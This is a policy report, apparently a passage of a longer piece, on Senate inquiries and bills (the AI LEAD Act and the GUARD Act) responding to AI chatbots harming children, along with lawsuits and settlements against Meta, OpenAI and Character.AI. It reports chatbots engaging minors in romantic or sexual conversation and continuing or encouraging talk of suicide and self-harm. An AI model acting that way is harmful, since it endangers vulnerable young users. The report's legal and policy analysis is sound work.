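Two days after the chatbot hearing, Hawley returned to written requests. His office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that he had asked Meta and four other companies for documents by 17 October. He told the companies that the subcommittee "expects your full cooperation", but did not threaten a subpoena.

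The annex to the letter to Meta, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025), contains 14 requests. Hawley asked for the dates, scope and results of every safety test concerning children, and for a list of the outside researchers and regulators who had warned the company, with its response to each. Answers to those two requests would show much of what the company knew and when. He also asked for the number of users under 18 on each type of plan.

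Other requests would have been hard for even a willing company to answer. Hawley asked Meta to identify "all instances" in which its chatbots had encouraged or failed to block content about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual interactions with minors. A company can search its logs for such conversations, but it often doesn't know about the ones its filters missed. He also asked how often someone "in the State" had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it to an older one within an hour, but he never said which state he meant. With the state specified, this would be a clever way to count children who lie about their age.

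The press release described the letters as a demand for communications about the companies' chatbot policies. But Hawley did not directly ask in the Meta annex for the rules that tell staff which replies to accept, or for the names of the people who approved them. Meta had already received those questions in August. If the other four companies got the same annex, Hawley never directly asked them for their equivalent of Meta's standards. Those documents would have tested his "same policy" remark. A request for "all documents" related to the other questions might have covered such rules, but a company's lawyers could easily have read it more narrowly.

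As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 Hawley had neither published the companies' answers nor subpoenaed any of them, and it is unclear how much they gave him. His letter offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for sensitive material, so the subcommittee may have some answers it has not released. It seems less likely that all five companies refused to answer anything, because Hawley had been quick to publicise Zuckerberg's refusal to testify and would have had good reason to publicise this too.

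Grassley has been more open about a different inquiry, into how companies detect and report the sexual exploitation of children. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Amazon, TikTok Send Youth Online Safety Reports to Senate* (2026) reported that eight companies had responded and Grassley had released material from the inquiry on 1 June. The companies could answer this inquiry more easily than Hawley's request for evidence of their own failures, because they could condemn child exploitation and describe their efforts against it.

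Hawley continued to send letters and invitations after the hearing. On 14 October 2025, three days before the deadline, he posted on X that Zuckerberg "should come to Capitol Hill" to explain planned changes to Meta's apps (Clifford, 2025, *Meta's Zuckerberg Must Explain App Changes, Senator Hawley Says*). In July 2026 he wrote to Meta again about its legal action against Wynn-Williams. In September he opened a separate investigation into OpenAI with 16 questions about its testing of AI systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The following month he and Blumenthal questioned Google about AI in schools (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

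Hawley has little time left to subpoena the companies. Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 elections, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that they take over the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship. A Democratic chair will decide whether to continue the chatbot investigation, in which several Democrats on the subcommittee have shown as much interest as Hawley has.

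### Who approved Meta's rules

In his letter of 15 August, Hawley told Zuckerberg, "We intend to learn who approved these policies". The leaked standards record approval by three departments and the chief ethicist, but they don't show who wrote the passages on children or whether anyone objected.

Internal messages that a New Mexico court released in January 2026 show that Meta's most senior people discussed romantic chatbots in early 2024, which makes it hard to believe that a few careless contractors wrote the policy on minors. But none of the published messages shows anyone approving the rule on "romantic or sensual" conversations or the reply to the eight-year-old.

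The New Mexico verdict against Meta did not settle the matter either. *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* (Lennett, 2026) describes this verdict and one in California as findings that companies were liable for harm to children related to social media. A jury could reach that conclusion without considering who had approved a rulebook for chatbots. Other documents from the New Mexico case, or from lawsuits still under way, may yet identify the people responsible.

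New Mexico's lawyers got further than Hawley largely because Meta could not refuse to take part in the lawsuit. A company that is being sued has to hand over relevant internal records, and a judge can punish it if it doesn't. Hawley had asked Meta for similar material five months before the court released those messages.

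## Why Hawley and Durbin wanted victims to be able to sue

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hawley said at the end of the September hearing that Congress should start by "opening the courthouse door" to victims, because he believed the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury". He said they always complain that rewriting an algorithm is hard, but that letting victims sue is not. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, agreed, telling the parents, "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change." In his opening statement, Durbin had announced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm their systems cause.

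Both senators thought the companies were harming children for profit, so they wanted that harm to cost the companies money. Allowing lawsuits would also spare Congress from having to work out in advance how to build a safe chatbot. A court would judge each product after something went wrong, and the risk of losing might lead a company to fix faults that no legislator had thought of.

All three families at the hearing were already suing under existing law, but they had no assurance that their claims would reach a jury. When Britt asked each witness to name one change that would make a difference, only Prinstein mentioned liability, as the last of four requests, though Doe and Torney had both raised it in their opening statements. Doe and Garcia wanted companies to test products before release, and Garcia also wanted age checks that would keep out under-18s. Raine called parental controls the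 minimum and said ChatGPT should not allow conversations like Adam's at all. Torney asked for age checks and no AI companions for minors.

### Durbin's tobacco comparison

Durbin cited his long fight with the tobacco industry as evidence that companies respond to pressure. He said that when he started, 25 percent of "the kids in grade schools" used tobacco products, and that fewer than 5 percent now did, although vaping remained a problem.

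Youth smoking has fallen, but his figures are imprecise. "Grade schools" usually means elementary schools, where smoking was never that common. His 25 percent is closer to the rate among older teenagers. In Monitoring the Future, a national survey, about 30% of high school seniors in the mid-1980s had smoked in the previous month. Among eighth-graders, the figure was 14% in 1991, the first year the survey covered them. The present-day number depends on what counts as tobacco. In the federal government's 2024 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 1.4% of middle and high school students currently smoked cigarettes, but 8.1% used some tobacco product, including e-cigarettes.

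It is harder to say how much of the fall came from lawsuits. Smokers and their families began suing in the 1950s and lost almost every case for four decades, partly because juries blamed the smokers. State governments did much better in the 1990s, when they sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest manufacturers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The manufacturers stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and they raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once. Smoking among high school seniors peaked in 1997 and then fell for two decades.

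Other policies were also reducing smoking at the time. States raised cigarette taxes repeatedly, and Congress increased the federal tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in 2009. Cities and states banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and in 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these policies from those of the lawsuits, since the 1998 settlement worked largely by raising prices and limiting advertising. The settlement also paid for a national anti-smoking campaign aimed at teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that this campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

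The history of tobacco therefore supports Durbin's general point that a powerful industry can be made to change, and lawsuits clearly helped. It gives much less support to the idea that lawsuits by victims are the quickest way to force that change. The suits that changed the industry came from states, after victims had spent 40 years losing in court. The one measure Durbin named at the hearing, the ban on smoking in aeroplanes, came from legislation he had pushed through the House in 1987.

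### A product, a service or speech

Blumenthal listed two defences that companies use against families, one of which is that a chatbot is a service and not a product. American law makes it easier to sue over a defective product. A person injured by faulty brakes can often win by showing that the brakes were dangerously defective, even if the manufacturer took care, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to show that the provider was careless. Blumenthal compared AI to a toaster or a car, "except it's intangible", but courts have long disagreed about whether intangible things such as software count as products.

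The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards. Blumenthal answered that a chatbot is "a service offered for profit" and so has no such protection. That is a poor answer, because newspapers and film studios also work for profit and the First Amendment protects them fully. Calling a chatbot a service is also hard to reconcile with his insistence that AI is a product.

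Prinstein said the problem was the programming that keeps children engaged and tricks them into believing the chatbot is human. "It's not the content," he said. A court can order a company to change how a product works without punishing it for an opinion. But design and content are hard to separate in a chatbot. Raine's complaint is partly about design, such as the fact that ChatGPT would continue a conversation about suicide, but the evidence of that design is the sentences ChatGPT wrote.

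Garcia's case produced the first important ruling on both defences. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her decision encouraged other families, but no other judge has to follow it.

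### Jane Doe and the $100

Doe described another obstacle, forced arbitration, in which a contract requires disputes to be decided by a private arbitrator rather than a jury. The public usually learns little about the evidence. She testified that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration by arguing that her son was bound by a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which "caps Character AI's liability at 100 dollars". She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration.

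Hawley asked Doe whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she replied, "That's correct." Hawley repeated the claim as proof of what the company thought her son's life was worth. Durbin and Blackburn also treated the $100 as an offer.

Character.AI later denied that it had offered Doe $100 or asserted that its liability was limited to that amount. Her lawyer responded by pointing to the company's terms of service, but nothing public shows that anyone offered to pay her $100. The company may have relied on the arbitration clause in those terms without yet relying on the liability cap. If so, Doe's prepared testimony was essentially accurate, the denial could be literally true, and Hawley was mistaken when he described the cap as an offer.

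A court might have refused to enforce the clause anyway, because American law generally lets minors cancel contracts and judges are often unwilling to enforce a tiny cap on liability for serious injury. But a family has to spend time and money to get that ruling. Doe also testified that Character.AI had compelled her son to give a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, while he was in a mental health institution and against his treatment team's advice. A right to sue would not spare other children such questioning, because a company being sued is normally entitled to question the person who says it harmed them.

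### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Hawley told the audience that he had already introduced legislation to let "every victim and every parent of a victim" sue. He did not name the bill, but it can't have been the AI LEAD Act, which Durbin was still planning to discuss with him. His office's releases from the period describe a bill to let victims of child sexual abuse material sue technology companies, almost certainly the STOP CSAM Act, which he and Durbin had introduced in May 2025. Hawley greatly overstated whom that bill would help. Federal law defines such material as images and video, so the bill would have done little for the parents beside him, whose sons had received text.

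The AI LEAD Act came much closer to what he had described. Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025 with Hawley as co-sponsor. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) classifies AI systems as products, which would settle Blumenthal's first problem. A victim could win against a developer in any of four ways:

1. by proving that the developer took too little care over the design;
2. by proving that it gave inadequate warnings;
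3. by proving that the product broke an express promise about it;
4. by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

The fourth route, strict liability, would matter most to families who cannot see a company's records, because they would not have to prove that the company knew of the danger or was careless. They would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, and OpenAI disputes that link in the Raine case.

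The drafters also anticipated the argument that nobody at the company wrote the harmful reply, so they defined "design" to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. In most design cases, a victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A family might point out, as Raine did, that ChatGPT already shut down some politically sensitive conversations. In cases about warnings, the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18.

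One section of the bill would address Doe's contract problem by barring companies from using terms that waive a user's rights, rule out "any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit liability. That would cover a $100 cap. It probably covers forced arbitration too, but the section does not mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to read a law as overriding arbitration agreements unless Congress is clear. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the court sent consumers to arbitration even though the statute they relied on referred to their "right to sue". Adding a sentence to the bill that explicitly covers arbitration would remove the doubt.

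Supporters presented the bill as ordinary law applied to a new product. The Transparency Coalition, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, said product liability already covered everything from car brakes to aspirin. But the bill reaches well beyond chatbots and children. It covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, and its definition of "harm" includes financial and reputational injury. A "developer" can be someone who modifies a system for personal use, so a hobbyist would face the same strict liability as OpenAI. That seems hard to justify from the evidence the subcommittee heard.

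Another objection is that the bill would unfairly judge companies by rules that did not exist when they released their products. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, with a four-year limit for suing. That would help families whose children have already suffered. Congress also cannot remove the First Amendment defence by statute. The drafters declared that the bill creates liability "without implicating expressive speech", but judges would have to decide case by case whether that was true.

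The bill would also let state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, so it includes the part of the tobacco precedent that worked best. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

The bill has not advanced since. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* records no step after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin, who did not seek re-election, leaves the Senate then, so Hawley or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

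### The GUARD Act's bans

The bill that advanced, the GUARD Act, takes a different approach. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 28 October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, the bill would ban companies from giving minors AI companions and make every chatbot disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

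As introduced, the bill set fines of up to $100,000 for companies that knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it. To prove this, a prosecutor would need the kind of internal evidence that Hawley lacked at the hearing. The bill also required companies to verify users' ages by a more reliable method than asking for a date of birth.

The bill Hawley got through committee does not give families a right to sue, although he had called lawsuits the place to start. The original text left enforcement to the US attorney general and the states, and Hawley's office mentioned no such right when the committee approved the bill. The bill does contain most of what Garcia and Torney asked for when Britt questioned them. Bans may also have been easier for senators to agree on than a liability law covering most of the software industry.

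Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object mainly to the age checks. A company has to check adults to identify minors, so every user may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan. People who ask chatbots about their health or sexuality would lose some anonymity, and hackers could steal the records. Critics also argue that the ban would keep teenagers from lawful and sometimes useful conversations, and that a general assistant might count as a companion if it responds warmly.

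Both sides can cite a Supreme Court decision. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The GUARD Act's provisions on sexual content look fairly safe under the Texas decision, but its ban on companions is more vulnerable because most of the conversations it would stop are not sexual.

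The sponsors answered that the danger justified firm rules. Hawley said Congress had a moral duty to set them, and Blumenthal had argued at the hearing that the issue was "not about censorship" but about a defective product. Their reply on privacy was more concrete because the bill as introduced limited what data companies could collect for age checks and how long they could keep it. Those limits reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, because a company has to receive sensitive data before it can delete it.

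The GUARD Act does not appear to have had a vote in the full Senate, and it too will lapse in January. It also competes with four other bills on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that another Senate committee has advanced these bills and that they conflict with a package the House has already passed. States are already acting, and PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described them in June as filling a vacuum that Congress had left.

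### What lawsuits have changed so far

No jury has yet decided any of the three families' cases, as far as the public record shows. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and others in Texas, Colorado and New York, apparently including Doe's. They did not disclose the terms. The Raine case against OpenAI still seems to be awaiting trial.

Companies changed their products after families sued. Character.AI introduced its separate model for under-18s two months after Garcia filed her case, and OpenAI released parental controls within weeks of Raine's. This is decent evidence for Durbin's view that liability gets companies' attention. It also suggests Hawley was wrong that nothing would change before a jury was involved, since the prospect of a jury may be enough. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is harder to credit to lawsuits alone,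 because it came after the Federal Trade Commission's order and the Senate hearing, and one day after Hawley introduced a bill to ban such products.

The settlements also had a drawback for everyone except the families. A trial would have made internal records public and tested whether a chatbot's design can be the legal cause of a suicide. Because Garcia's case ended early, the next family to sue has to argue those points again.

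Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states shows what a much larger case can achieve. The states had sued in 2023 over features of Facebook and Instagram that they said encouraged compulsive use, and Meta settled eight days after the trial began. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026), Meta will limit under-18s to two hours a day by default and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise. It must also hide like counts from them and pay for an independent auditor. These terms reduce the engagement that Hawley and Durbin blamed for the harm, and go further than anything Meta had done voluntarily.

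Meta will pay at most $17 billion over ten years. Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* that Meta can withhold about $5.3 billion until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and pay similar sums. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, doubted they would, since neither company was part of the case, and worried that teenagers would find ways around the controls. She still approved the deal the same day, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. Even the full amount comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, so the required changes to the apps probably matter more than the money.

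The California announcement does not mention chatbots. A daily limit on Instagram may cut the time teenagers spend with the chatbots inside it, but the limit does not cover WhatsApp, which has the same assistant. The settlement is evidence that suing Meta can change its conduct, but not that its chatbots have become safer. As in the tobacco precedent, states brought the case.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows the limits of relying on victims' lawsuits. The company announced it in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Character.AI had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of young users, though nobody has shown how much the suits contributed to the bankruptcy. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, and the company said when it announced the auction that the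 service would keep running. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits, puts secured lenders ahead of injured people for payment, and lets a buyer take the business free of most old claims.

Much of the money had left Character.AI long before the hearing. Durbin said there that Google had paid the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer $2.7 billion to return. That figure was the reported value of the whole deal, in which Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, and a large part of it went to investors. Google completed the deal in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Her lawyers also named Google as a defendant, and Google could afford to pay damages.

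If a developer is insolvent, the AI LEAD Act lets victims recover from a separate company that deployed the system. Character.AI both built and ran its chatbots, so children it had already harmed would have no one else to sue under that rule.
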